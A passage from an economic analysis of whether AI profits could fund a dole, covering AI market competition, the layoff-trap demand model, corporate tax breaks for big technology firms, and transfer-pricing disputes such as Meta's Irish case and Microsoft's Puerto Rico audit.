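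The scale of spending on AI protects established developers from new competitors. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Few new companies could match that. But firms with large fixed costs are prone to price wars. An idle data center costs almost as much as a busy one, so any sale that more than covers electricity and other running expenses is better than none. If several developers have bought more capacity than customers want at current prices, they could undercut one another to fill it.

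Customers may also find it hard to leave. PitchBook argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is so deeply built into companies' software and compliance systems that they would keep it even if a rival offered a better model. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, written for corporate customers, warns about this and recommends resisting long contracts and considering several models.

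Control of distribution can also protect profits, though not necessarily the developer's. Cloud companies sell AI models to their own customers and take a share of the revenue. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open-weight models. The purchase would give Nvidia, the most profitable company in the supply chain, some control over the distribution of the models most likely to push prices down.

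Anthropic expects its margins to improve as long-term contracts replace expensive short-term computing. It would keep that saving only if its competitors' costs did not also fall. If computing power becomes plentiful for everyone, the market moves from the middle column of the table toward the last one, and most of the saving goes to customers. Suppliers of whatever remains scarce, currently chips and data centers, look more likely to keep their profits. That would fit what Growiec and colleagues predict for the long run, when income moves from AI software to hardware.

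### The demand objection

One objection is that workers are also customers, so if enough firms dismiss them, sales fall, and so do the profits meant to fund the dole.

A popular version appeared in February 2026 in "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay by James Van Geelen, founder of the analysis firm Citrini Research, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur. Fortune (2026) summed up its scenario as one in which AI is fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand. The essay calls output "Ghost GDP" if it is recorded in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

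Economists soon objected to the phrase. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), from the economics newsletter Economic Forces, points out that every dollar of output is somebody's income. If less of that income goes to workers, more goes to owners, who spend some and save the rest. Their savings pay for investment such as data centers. Cheaper production also lowers prices, so people can buy more with the same money. According to Fortune (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities similarly argued that higher productivity lowers costs and raises real income.

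They are right that output cannot vanish in this way. But income also equals output in a recession, when both are low, so this equality does not guarantee that owners will spend or invest enough to keep output up.

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas put the objection into a formal model in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, who include one another's workers. For each job a firm gives to AI, it saves the wage minus the cost of the AI. The industry loses some sales because the dismissed worker has less to spend:

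lost sales per job = wage × share of lost pay not recovered × share of income spent on the industry's products

Suppose a firm replaces a worker paid $50,000 with AI that costs $20,000, saving $30,000. The worker recovers 10% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent 80% of the rest on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $50,000 × 0.9 × 0.8, or $36,000, in sales. If ten firms share the market equally, each loses $3,600.

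The firm that dismisses the worker comes out $26,400 ahead, and its nine competitors lose $32,400 between them. Together the firms are $6,000 worse off. Each firm still has a reason to automate, because if it held back, layoffs at other firms would still reduce its sales and it would forgo the saving. Once they have all automated, both the owners and the workers are poorer. Even if all the firms understood this, a promise to hold back would be unreliable, since each could gain by breaking it.

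The full model adds a cost of fitting AI into the business, which rises as a firm automates more of its work:

share of work each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that would maximize their joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k

In these formulas, s is the saving per job, ℓ is the lost sales per job, N is the number of firms, and k sets how quickly the cost of integrating AI rises. With k at $40,000, each firm in the example automates 66% of its work. The second formula gives a negative number, so the firms would earn most by automating nothing. The gap between the two shares widens with more firms because each bears a smaller part of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would not automate too much. More competition can therefore reduce taxable profit both by lowering prices and by causing excessive automation.

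A universal basic income does not change the result in this model. It adds the same amount to sales however many workers a firm dismisses, so the gain from each dismissal stays at $26,400. A tax on profit does not change the result either, because the choices that maximize a firm's total profit also maximize the 79% it keeps. Falk and Tsoukalas count this as a failure because they want to prevent excessive automation. For a government that only wants to fund a dole, it is partly good news, because the tax would not shrink the profits being taxed. The model leaves out investors who might refuse to put up money at the higher tax rate.

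A dole paid only to people without work has a different effect, because it replaces part of the lost wage. In the example, a dole of $12,000 on top of the $5,000 the worker already recovers would reduce lost sales from $36,000 to $26,400. That is less than the $30,000 saving, so automation would raise the firms' joint profit, not counting what they pay for the dole. They would still automate too much, but the damage would be smaller.

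The paper proposes a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that other firms lose when the worker is dismissed. In this example, the tax would be $32,400. A firm that automated a job would then lose $6,000, the same amount that firms lose jointly, so no firm would do it. The tax would prevent the automation but raise no money for a dole. When AI saves more than the lost sales, firms still automate some jobs and the tax raises revenue. A government that depended on this revenue would have a reason to set the tax too low to prevent excessive automation. It would also have to measure how much each firm automates, and firms might move the automated work abroad.

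Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, replied in Forward Future that the paper treats basic income as a fixed sum that cannot affect behavior and then finds that it has no effect. He argues that people with a secure income can afford to retrain, wait for a better job or start a business, and would therefore recover more of their lost pay. They might also spend more on things made by people. He quotes the paper's caution that its result "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI designs."

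Santens is right about the logic, but his evidence is weaker. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and he cites research that found it had no effect on overall employment and led to some increase in part-time work. This suggests that people do not stop working when they get a modest payment, but it does not show that people replaced by machines would find new work at similar pay.

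A larger weakness is that, in the basic model, none of the $50,000 that used to be a wage comes back as sales. The $20,000 that the firm pays for AI is income for the AI supplier and for the supplier's workers, investors and electricity company. The $30,000 saving is income for the firm's owners. Whether demand falls across the economy depends on how much of this income the recipients spend or invest. In a later version of the model, owners spend some of their profit and the gap is smaller.

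In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an economy in which workers spend everything they earn, while rich owners also value wealth for its own sake and save more of their income. When automation moves income from workers to owners, consumption falls. Firms expect weak sales and invest less, so output falls and unemployment rises even though the technology has improved.

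If the central bank instead keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom. Investment rises first, and workers' consumption eventually rises too, because the growth in output more than makes up for their smaller share of it. But the central bank may have to accept higher inflation early on. Later, demand may be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high. Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump. They recommend subsidies for employment or cuts in labor taxes to help the central bank. Either would be awkward for a government that gets three quarters of its revenue from labor and also wants to pay for a dole.

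Weak demand is a real but avoidable risk to AI profits. Moving money from owners who would leave it idle to people who would spend it could reduce that risk.

### Whether the dole can pay for itself

Funding a dole from profits may seem circular, because the people who receive it are also the customers who supply the profits. To see whether it can work, consider an economy that produces $100 billion of goods a month and whose only public spending is the dole. Workers earn $30 billion and owners receive $70 billion, of which they need $20 billion to replace worn-out equipment and $10 billion as a normal return.

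The state taxes the owners $25 billion and pays it out as a dole. Workers then spend $30 billion, recipients spend $25 billion, and owners spend or invest the remaining $45 billion. Firms sell $100 billion of goods, which supplies the same wages, profits and tax the next month, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

The dole moves a quarter of what the economy produces from owners to recipients without creating any goods. A baker who pays $25 in tax and then sells $25 of bread to someone on the dole has the same money as before and $25 less bread. Owners as a group cannot get the tax back through higher sales, so it makes no sense for them to welcome the dole on the grounds that it gives their customers money to spend.

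A slump is the exception. If owners leave $15 billion unspent, firms sell only $85 billion of goods and cut production to match. If the state instead taxes that $15 billion and dole recipients spend it, firms can put idle machines back to work, and output and profits rise until the machines are fully in use.

Beyond that point the dole has a limit:

largest dole that can last = output − wages − replacement of equipment − normal return

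In the example this is $40 billion. If the state takes $55 billion, owners have $15 billion left, which is not even enough to replace worn-out equipment, and production falls. If output eventually drops by a fifth while people still spend $100 billion, prices rise by 25%, and a dole of $25 billion buys only what $20 billion bought before. Printing more money for the dole would raise prices further without replacing any equipment. A real government would also have to pay for its other services out of the $40 billion or out of taxes on wages.

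Some AI profits may leave the country. In Bayraktar's model, automation profits that belong to owners outside the country's households do not add to those households' income. A tax collected before the profits leave could keep some of the money in the country.

Competition can remove the $40 billion in rent without reducing output. Suppose wages stay at $30 billion and firms cut their prices until owners cover only replacement costs and a normal return. Owners then get 30% of the goods, and workers can buy the other 70%, more than twice as much as before. With no rent left to tax, the state would have to tax workers' pay or spending to give a quarter of the output to people without work.

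## How profitable technology firms lawfully pay little tax

AI firms with large, lasting profits can lawfully owe little tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla together reported $315 billion of US profit for 2025 and paid 4.9% of it in federal income tax, according to Gardner's *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (2026). Tesla paid none, and the four together would have paid $51 billion more at the statutory rate of 21%.

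Gardner works for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that campaigns for higher corporate taxes. A later ITEP release, *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026), reports that Microsoft received the most tax breaks of any company, worth $18.7 billion in its 2026 financial year. Alphabet received $18.4 billion, Amazon $17.4 billion, Meta $13.7 billion, the bank JPMorgan Chase $8.3 billion and Nvidia $6.8 billion. Low rates are common outside technology too. In ITEP's *Corporate Tax Watch*, 706 profitable companies paid an average tax rate of 10.4%, the lowest the group has found in more than 40 years.

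ITEP calculates a company's tax breaks by taking 21% of the US profit it reports to shareholders and subtracting the federal income tax it reports for the year. Meta reported $79 billion of US profit, 21% of which is about $16.5 billion. It reported $2.8 billion of tax, so ITEP counts $13.7 billion as tax breaks.

Michel, who wants to abolish the corporate income tax, objects in *Did 88 Corporations Really Pay No Income Tax on Billions of Profits?* that the profit and the tax are calculated under different rules. In his example, a company earns $10 million and spends it all on equipment. Its accounts spread the cost over ten years and show a $9 million profit, while its tax return deducts the whole cost at once and shows none. ITEP would report that the company paid no tax on $9 million of profit. Michel says the company's economic profit is also zero, which goes too far, since its owners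 still have equipment worth about $9 million. But he is right that the company has used up its deductions for the equipment and will owe more tax later.

Companies have also objected that they paid more tax in 2025 than ITEP's figures suggest. Gardner (2026), in *The Big Corporations That Avoided All Federal Income Taxes*, answers that those payments include tax owed to other countries and tax on earlier years' income. His measure reasonably estimates what the federal government collects on one year's profit, but not what it will collect over the life of an investment.

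Federal corporate income tax brought in $86 billion less in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year than a year earlier, a drop of 24%, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for December 2025* (2026) attributes the decline in the fiscal year's first quarter to larger deductions for investment under the 2025 tax law, which outweighed underlying growth in receipts. Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, says AI spending is a big reason for the decline in corporate tax payments.

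### The deductions and credits

*How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner, 2026) breaks down the tax savings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla. The individual savings add up to slightly more than the overall saving of $51 billion because other rules raised the companies' tax.

| Tax break | Saving in 2025 | Effect on the company's tax |
|---|---|---|
| Faster deduction of equipment | $15.3 billion | Postpones it |
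| Catch-up deductions for earlier research | $13.8 billion | Postpones it |
| Stock options | $9.7 billion | Lowers it permanently |
| Research credit | $8.8 billion | Lowers it permanently |
| Deduction for export income | $4.5 billion | Lowers it permanently |
| Losses from earlier years | $0.2 billion | Offsets earlier losses |

Companies used to deduct the cost of a server over about six tax years. The 2025 law permanently restored expensing, so they can now deduct the full cost in the year of purchase. A temporary rule extends expensing to factories, which helps chipmakers, but the owner of an ordinary commercial building still deducts its cost over 39 years. For a data center, most of the benefit therefore comes from the equipment inside.

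From 2022, companies also had to spread deductions for their research costs over five years. The 2025 law let them deduct domestic research costs immediately again, along with any they had not yet deducted from earlier years. Much of the 2025 saving came from this backlog, so that part will not recur every year.

The stock option deduction grows when share prices rise. Suppose a company gives an employee options that it values at $100,000, and the employee later makes $500,000 by exercising them. The company's accounts show an expense of $100,000, but its tax return deducts $500,000. ITEP counts the $84,000 of tax saved on the extra $400,000 as a tax break. Michel points out that the employee must declare the same $500,000 as income. At the top federal rate of 37%, the employee owes $185,000, while the whole deduction saves the company $105,000, so the government gains more tax than it loses.

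A $1 tax credit cuts a company's tax by $1, while a $1 deduction cuts it by 21 cents. Meta received $3.9 billion in research credits for 2025, according to Gardner's *Meta's Federal Tax Rate Hits an All-Time Low* (2026). ITEP says Meta claims the credit even for the data center equipment that runs its AI. The export deduction applies a lower rate to income that American companies earn abroad from patents, software and similar assets. Michel says it led companies such as Google to bring those assets, and the taxable income from them, back to the United States.

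Congress tried to limit how far large companies can reduce their tax. Since 2023, companies with average profits above $1 billion have faced a minimum tax of 15% on the profit they report to shareholders. But the law lets them subtract accelerated depreciation from that profit first, so the minimum tax does little to limit the largest deduction in the table. The Treasury has since weakened the minimum tax further. *Meta Made $8B From Treasury Guidance On Minimum Tax* (Pinner, 2026) reports that Meta booked a benefit of more than $8 billion from one piece of Treasury guidance.

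Auditors may reject some of the tax benefits that firms claim. Meta disclosed $2.8 billion of such benefits for 2025 that it was not confident of keeping. Gardner calls them "probably-illegal", but a company that claims a doubtful deduction and discloses the doubt is not refusing to pay tax. Most of the savings come from rules that Congress deliberately enacted.

### How borrowing turns expensing into a subsidy

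With expensing, the government in effect pays 21% of an investment's cost and takes 21% of what it brings in, so only economic rent, the profit above a normal return, bears a net tax. A company that spends $100 on servers saves $21 in tax and puts in $79 of its own money. If the servers bring in $108 a year later, the company keeps $85.32 after tax. That is a normal return of 8% on its $79, the same rate it would have earned without the tax.

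If the company borrows the $79 at 8% interest, it owes the lender $85.32, exactly what it has left after tax. It would break even without an interest deduction. Deducting the $6.32 of interest saves it another $1.33 in tax, so it comes out ahead on an investment that earned no rent.

The extra deduction can make a bad investment profitable for the company. With it, the company breaks even if the servers bring in only $106.32, a return of 6.3%, even though lenders charge 8%. In that case the state contributes $21 and gets back $21 a year later, with no interest.

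The state could recover the $1.33 by taxing the lender's interest income at the same rate. But the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) explains that most interest goes untaxed, partly because it accumulates in retirement accounts. The report estimates the share of an investment's lifetime return that goes in tax, counting taxes on both the company and its investors. For corporate equipment bought with borrowed money, the rate is -21.2%, which means the tax system subsidizes the purchase. The rate is 9.3% if shareholders supply the money, and 3.3% for the usual mix of the two. Research funded by the usual mix is subsidized even more heavily, at a rate of -47.2%.

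The 2025 law loosened the cap on how much interest a company can deduct. For example, a data center owner might have earnings of $10 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, and depreciation of $6 billion. The old cap, 30% of earnings after depreciation, would let it deduct up to $1.2 billion of interest. The new cap, 30% of earnings before depreciation, lets it deduct up to $3 billion. Brosy (2025), in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, estimates that across all types of asset, debt-financed corporate investment faces a tax rate of -3.5%, a subsidy, when the company can deduct all its interest and 30% when it can deduct none. He sees a strong case for limiting interest deductions further now that expensing is back. Congress could then end the subsidy and still leave the normal return untaxed.

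### AI developers that make losses

A company without taxable profit owes no corporate income tax, and its losses can reduce its tax in later years. Under US law it can carry losses forward indefinitely, but they can offset only 80% of its taxable income in any one year.

Suppose a developer loses $40 billion and then earns $20 billion a year. In each of the first two profitable years, it deducts $16 billion of past losses and pays 21% tax on the remaining $4 billion, or $840 million. In the third year it deducts the last $8 billion and pays $2.5 billion, and in the fourth it pays the full $4.2 billion. Over the first three profitable years, the state collects 7% of the developer's profit.

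That is still 21% of the developer's overall profit of $20 billion ($60 billion of profit less $40 billion of losses). The developer has even lost some value, because its losses earned no interest while it waited to deduct them.

These losses delay funding for a dole. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI loses about $44 billion a year. If its losses for tax purposes are similar, each year of them will let it earn $44 billion of later profit untaxed, postponing or removing $9.2 billion of tax. If OpenAI never becomes profitable, the state pays for none of those losses but also collects no tax on profits.

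### Tax postponed and tax never paid

Expensing changes when a company takes a deduction, not how much it deducts in total. How long the government waits for its money depends on whether the company's spending keeps growing. Suppose a company with large profits from other businesses starts to buy servers, each of which it would otherwise deduct in equal parts over five years:

| Year | Spending on servers | Deduction without expensing | Effect of expensing on that year's tax |
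|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $20 billion | $16.8 billion less |
| 2 | $150 billion | $50 billion | $21.0 billion less |
| 3 | $200 billion | $90 billion | $23.1 billion less |
| 4 | $200 billion | $130 billion | $14.7 billion less |
| 5 | $200 billion | $170 billion | $6.3 billion less |
| 6 | $100 billion | $170 billion | $14.7 billion more |
| 7 | $100 billion | $160 billion | $12.6 billion more |

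The company pays less tax each year while spending rises. Once spending levels off in year 3, the annual saving shrinks, and after spending falls the company pays some of the tax back. By the end of year 5 it has postponed $82 billion in tax. If it keeps buying $100 billion of servers a year, it will repay about half of the postponed tax and owe the other $42 billion for as long as the purchases continue. This is why Wamhoff and Gardner compare accelerated depreciation to interest-free loans that can last indefinitely.

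York estimates in *Here's Why Corporate Taxes May Appear Lower After the OBBBA* that expensing equipment across the whole economy costs the federal government $66.3 billion in the first year but only $21.5 billion in the tenth. (The OBBBA is the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax law.) The cost is higher in the first years because companies deduct new equipment in full while still deducting part of the cost of equipment they bought earlier.

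Ending expensing for data centers would therefore raise less than the large first-year deductions suggest. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed denying expensing to most AI data centers. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that his bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036, because companies would by then be taking deductions postponed from earlier years. Over ten years the bill would raise $29.9 billion, or about $3 billion a year, which is less than 1% of the cost of paying $1,000 a month to 30 million adults without work.

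Postponed tax may also never be paid. If the servers earn less than they cost, the state never recovers its full contribution. A private partner in a failed project would lose money in the same way, but a government that had promised a dole from the proceeds would still have to fund it some other way.

### The case for expensing

York, Lautz and their colleagues work for the Tax Foundation, which favors expensing because slower deductions discourage worthwhile investment. A company that spends $100 today and deducts it over several years never recovers the full cost in real terms, because later deductions are worth less. York estimates that expensing equipment and research will make the economy 0.7% larger in the long run.

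Past versions of the policy raised investment. Brosy cites Zwick and Mahon, who used company tax data to study a 2001 law that let companies deduct 30% of equipment costs immediately. The law raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% relative to other assets, and small firms responded almost twice as strongly as large ones. But companies with income above $1 billion a year claimed over 80% of corporate deductions under full expensing from 2018 to 2022, according to congressional data that Senator Warren's office (2025) published. The Congressional Research Service expects the 2025 changes to raise business investment by only about 1.3%.

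Immediate deduction gives companies only a small incentive to buy AI servers. Brosy calculates that deducting the cost of computers on the normal schedule is worth about 90% as much as deducting it immediately. Expensing $100 of servers therefore adds the equivalent of $10 in deductions, which saves $2.10 in tax. A 2% discount is unlikely to decide whether Microsoft builds a data center, and when chips are scarce, part of the discount may be absorbed by higher chip prices. ITEP goes further, finding "no evidence whatsoever" that AI companies need tax breaks to build. That dismisses the earlier studies too quickly, although they covered ordinary equipment purchases rather than a race to build data centers.

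Rising share prices do not prove that AI firms are undertaxed either, because, as Bunn and Muresiano argue, the firms have not yet earned the taxable profits that investors expect. If a company's market value rises by $500 billion, corporate tax will apply to the expected profits if and when the company earns them. A tax on the higher value would charge the company for income it might never earn.

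Existing taxes on companies, capital gains and property would capture only some of any unusually high returns from AI, though Lautz and colleagues conclude that they are likely to capture such returns. A 21% corporate tax leaves the company with 79% of those returns, even before credits and other permanent savings. Shareholders owe capital gains tax only when they sell, and under US law, heirs owe no income tax on gains that built up before the owner died. Companies owe property tax whether or not they make a profit, and Bunn and Muresiano note that data centers helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower residents' tax burdens in 2025. But that money goes to local government, not to a national dole.

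### What the state collects during a building boom

The public capture rate is likely to be lowest while companies are building fastest. Adding back each kind of postponed tax to what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla paid gives a rough idea of how far it could recover. The last column shows how much profit would pay for the narrow dole, which costs $360 billion a year:

| | Tax as a share of US profit | Profit needed for the narrow dole |
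|---|---|---|
| As reported for 2025 | 4.9% | $7.3 trillion (1.5 times all current corporate profits) |
| Without the research catch-up | 9.3% | $3.9 trillion (0.8 times) |
| Also without faster deduction of equipment | 14.1% | $2.5 trillion (0.5 times) |

The last rate is close to the 14.5% used earlier to estimate how capable AI must become to fund a dole, so that figure is plausible for a time when AI investment has leveled off, but too high for a boom. Microsoft paid 2.4% in federal tax on the $101 billion of US profit it reported for its latest financial year, and two thirds of its tax savings came from accelerated depreciation, according to Gardner's *Microsoft Reports a 2.44 Percent Federal Tax Rate* (2026).

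These rates cover all of the companies' US profit, most of which does not come from AI. Amazon, for example, can use the cost of AI servers to reduce tax on profit from its shops. Until the servers earn more than companies are spending on new ones, AI can reduce the tax that the state already collects.

The government recovers some of the lost tax from suppliers. When a cloud company buys $100 of Nvidia's chips, it saves $21 of tax, but the sale also raises Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia reports $60 of the price as profit in the United States and pays full tax on it, the government recovers $12.60.

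Raising the tax rate during the boom would bring in more only from companies that still have taxable profit. It would also lower the after-tax return on servers that companies have already bought. A company that spent $100 on servers and deducted it at 21% put in $79 after tax. If the servers then brought in $108, taxed at 33%, the company would keep $72.36, less than it put in. The government would gain from the change, but companies that expected it would buy fewer servers.

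A government could borrow to pay a dole until the postponed tax arrives, but it would then be relying on the same AI profits as the companies and their lenders. If competition passed those profits on to customers, the government would have helped pay for the servers and would still owe the money it borrowed for the dole.

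## Court disputes over where technology profits are taxed

A company can lower its tax in one country by reporting the profit in another. This is easier with software than with factories, because a company can assign its code to a foreign subsidiary by signing a contract, without moving staff or machines. Tax authorities have challenged such arrangements at Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. They have won some of the disputes and lost others, and all have been slow.

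### How the price of a license moves profit

Suppose an American AI developer owns a subsidiary in a country that taxes profit at 15%. The subsidiary sells access to the developer's model outside the United States for $10 billion a year and spends $2 billion on computing and staff. Out of the remaining $8 billion it pays its parent a fee for the right to use the model. The fee makes no difference to the group's profit before tax, since the parent owns the subsidiary, but it decides how much of the $8 billion each country can tax:

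| | Fee of $7 billion | Fee of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's profit from the fee | $7 billion | $1 billion |
| Subsidiary's profit | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| US tax at 21% | $1.47 billion | $0.21 billion |
| Foreign tax at 15% | $0.15 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Total tax | $1.62 billion | $1.26 billion |

The lower fee cuts the group's US tax by $1.26 billion a year and raises its tax in the other country by $900 million, so the group saves $360 million.

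Transfer pricing is how companies in the same group set prices for dealings with each other. Tax law in most countries requires an arm's-length price, which is the price unrelated companies would have agreed on in the same circumstances. An auditor can check the price of coffee beans against other sales, but for highly profitable intangible assets, comparable deals between unrelated companies "simply do not occur in normal business settings," according to the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025).

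Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output, are an asset of this kind. Developers do not normally sell a rival full rights to their best model, so an auditor has to estimate the price from the profit the model should bring. If that profit grows or shrinks at a steady rate, its value today is:

value = first year's profit / (discount rate − yearly growth rate)

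The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and taking the risk. Suppose the foreign rights to a new model are expected to earn a profit of $2 billion in the first year, and the discount rate is 15%. If the profit then grows by 5% a year, the rights are worth $20 billion. If better models from competitors halve the profit every year, the rights are worth $3.1 billion. Nobody knows at the time which forecast is right, so an auditor would have trouble proving that a developer chose the lower one in bad faith.

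Developers license models to cloud companies that resell them, and auditors can compare those licenses with a developer's transfers to its own foreign subsidiary. The comparison is imperfect because a reseller gets the right to sell existing models for a share of the revenue, while a subsidiary may get permanent foreign rights to the technology and to every later version it helps pay for. Developers also use their existing models and code to build new ones, so it is hard to determine how much of a future model's value was included in the first transfer.

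US law now gives companies less reason to move intellectual property rights abroad. In 2010, when Facebook transferred such rights to Ireland, the US corporate tax rate was 35% and the Irish rate was 12.5%. A US deduction for export income can now reduce the tax on foreign license fees to about 14%.

### Meta's transfer to Ireland

In September 2010, Facebook, now Meta, gave its Irish subsidiary the rights to its business outside the United States and Canada. The two companies agreed to share the cost of developing the technology further. The Irish subsidiary was a holding company with no employees and named the Cayman Islands as its place of management, although one of its own subsidiaries employed nearly 200 people in Dublin. The U.S. Tax Court found that Facebook had chosen Ireland partly to reduce its worldwide tax rate and partly for the country's workforce and closeness to new markets.

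Facebook valued the rights at $6.3 billion: $4.1 billion for its relationships with users, advertisers and app developers, $1.7 billion for technology, and $0.5 billion for its brand. The subsidiary was to pay in yearly installments. For 2010 it paid about $100 million, $5 million in cash and the rest as a promise to pay its parent later.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) valued the same rights at $13.9 billion in 2016. It raised its figure to $21.2 billion a month before the trial, then lowered it to $19.9 billion afterward. Meta's main expert lowered his valuation from $8.6 billion in his first report to $8.0 billion in his second and $5.9 billion at trial. Judge Cary Douglas Pugh wrote that the court had read the experts' evidence with "a large shaker of salt."

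Meta's Tax Court case covered only 2010, for which the IRS initially demanded $1.73 million. Meta warned investors that it might owe as much as $9 billion if the IRS applied its position to later years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* (2025).

The IRS used the income method in its regulations. This method compares what the subsidiary would earn from the rights, after paying its share of development costs, with what it would earn in a more modest role, licensing the technology and selling advertising for a routine return. For the rights, the subsidiary owes its parent the difference between the present values of the two forecasts. If the first is worth $20 billion and the second $4 billion, it owes $16 billion.

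In May 2025 the court upheld the method and the regulations behind it, but rejected several of the numbers the IRS had used. It left out a category of forecast revenue that the IRS had counted, and it used a discount rate of 17.7%, which came from Facebook's accountants. A higher discount rate makes future profits worth less today. At 17.7%, $1 billion due in ten years is worth $196 million, compared with $295 million at 13%.

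The IRS had also argued that its valuation matched the price of Facebook's shares in private sales. The court drew no conclusion from that, because share prices often differ from the value of a company's expected profits. An AI developer's high share price may therefore not prove that it undercharged a subsidiary for its models.

The court left the two sides to calculate the exact price. Facebook arrived at about $7.79 billion and the IRS at about $8.24 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025). On these figures, the IRS won between 11% and 14% of the increase it had sought. *Facebook Decision Enables IRS to Seek CWI Enforcement Against Meta* (Curtis, Avi-Yonah and Chamberlain, 2025) points out that Facebook was the third taxpayer, after the software company Veritas and then Amazon, to defeat most or all of the IRS's adjustment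 in such a case.

They also argued that Meta's victory could be costly, because the ruling left the IRS free to try another approach. In September 2025 the IRS demanded $15.89 billion in tax for 2017 to 2019, mostly over the same transfer. The University of Miami Business Law Review's *Meta v. IRS* puts the penalties at another $58 million. The net cost to Meta would be lower, because reporting more profit in the US would reduce some of its other US taxes on foreign earnings.

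The first case depended on what a reasonable person would have expected in 2010. For the later years, the IRS relies on a rule that lets it revise the price based on what the rights actually earned. The IRS divides the present value of the subsidiary's profits by the present value of its investment, and can generally revise the price if the ratio is above 1.5. A subsidiary that invested $10 billion and earned $25 billion, both in present value, would have a ratio of 2.5.

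Meta petitioned the Tax Court in December 2025. It argues that the earlier ruling settled the matter and that the revisions violate the arm's-length standard (TaxProf Blog, *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court*, 2025). It calls the new claim a "do-over" (Law360, *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*). The IRS replies that a ruling on the original price does not prevent later adjustments (Moses, *IRS Says Meta Pricing Adjustments Not Barred By Prior Ruling*, 2026). The IRS also wants to add roughly $3 billion to Meta's income for 2017 and 2018 because, it says, the Irish subsidiary should have shared the cost of employees' stock options (Moses, *Meta Must Share Option Costs Post-Altera, IRS Says*, 2026).

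In June 2026, the Tax Court declined to consider Meta's objection to the interest on its disputed tax bill until it has decided whether Meta owes any tax, according to Pinner (2026) in *Tax Court Tosses Meta's Interest Claim In $16B Dispute*.

The outcome matters for AI because a developer could transfer its models while it is still losing money, when a low forecast is easiest to defend. If the IRS wins, a low initial price would no longer protect a successful model's profits from US tax. The IRS can use the rule to raise the price after a success, but a company cannot use it to claim a refund after a failure. Facebook faced that risk in 2010, when it did not know whether its business would survive the move from desktop computers to phones.

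### Microsoft's factory in Puerto Rico

The largest known claim in an IRS audit concerns profits that Microsoft channeled to Puerto Rico, where it had negotiated a low tax rate. In 2005 it sold valuable software rights to an 85-person factory it owned there, which copied Windows and Office onto CDs. Some Microsoft executives called the arrangement a "pure tax play", according to *How a slick accounting maneuver led to a $29 billion tax bill* (Kiel, 2023).

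By 2011, the IRS had proposed only a modest adjustment. It withdrew that finding after a new unit for cross-border deals took an interest, and the agency hired a corporate law firm to help. Microsoft and other technology companies responded by lobbying Congress to restrain the IRS. In a court dispute over documents the IRS wanted, the judge ordered Microsoft to hand them over and wrote that avoiding or evading tax appeared to be "a significant purpose, if not the sole purpose" of the transactions. The ruling did not decide how much tax Microsoft owed.

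In September 2023 the IRS sent Microsoft notices proposing $28.9 billion in additional tax for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. Microsoft said it had followed the rules and that, even if the IRS won, tax it had since paid on its foreign profits would reduce the bill by about $10 billion.

Microsoft said in its July 2026 annual report that it was still contesting the notices before the IRS's appeals office and that the audit of 2014 to 2017 was unfinished. Kiel writes that appeals officers often settle for much less than the auditors asked because they fear losing in court. They also work in secret, so the public may never learn which arguments prevailed. If the talks fail, the Tax Court could begin considering profits Microsoft earned more than twenty years ago.

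Microsoft's main foreign center is now in Ireland, which produced 81% of its foreign profit in the year to June 2026. Much of that profit comes from real sales to foreign customers. In the same year Microsoft paid $6.5 billion of income tax to Ireland, about $1,200 for each person living there, and $6.2 billion to the US federal government.

### Apple in Ireland and Amazon in Luxembourg

Ireland received so much revenue from foreign companies that it had reason to side with Apple when the European Commission ordered the country to collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from the company. The Commission, the European Union's executive body, can forbid a government to favor one company, and it treats a special tax deal as a form of subsidy, though it cannot set national tax rates.

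Two Apple subsidiaries incorporated in Ireland held the rights to sell Apple products across much of the world. In 1991 and 2007 the Irish tax authority approved a method that assigned most of their profit to "head offices" that had no staff or premises and were not based in any country. The European Commission calculated that the main sales company's tax rate had fallen to 0.005% by 2014, or €50 per million euros of profit. In 2016 it told Ireland to recover the unpaid tax for 2003 to 2014.

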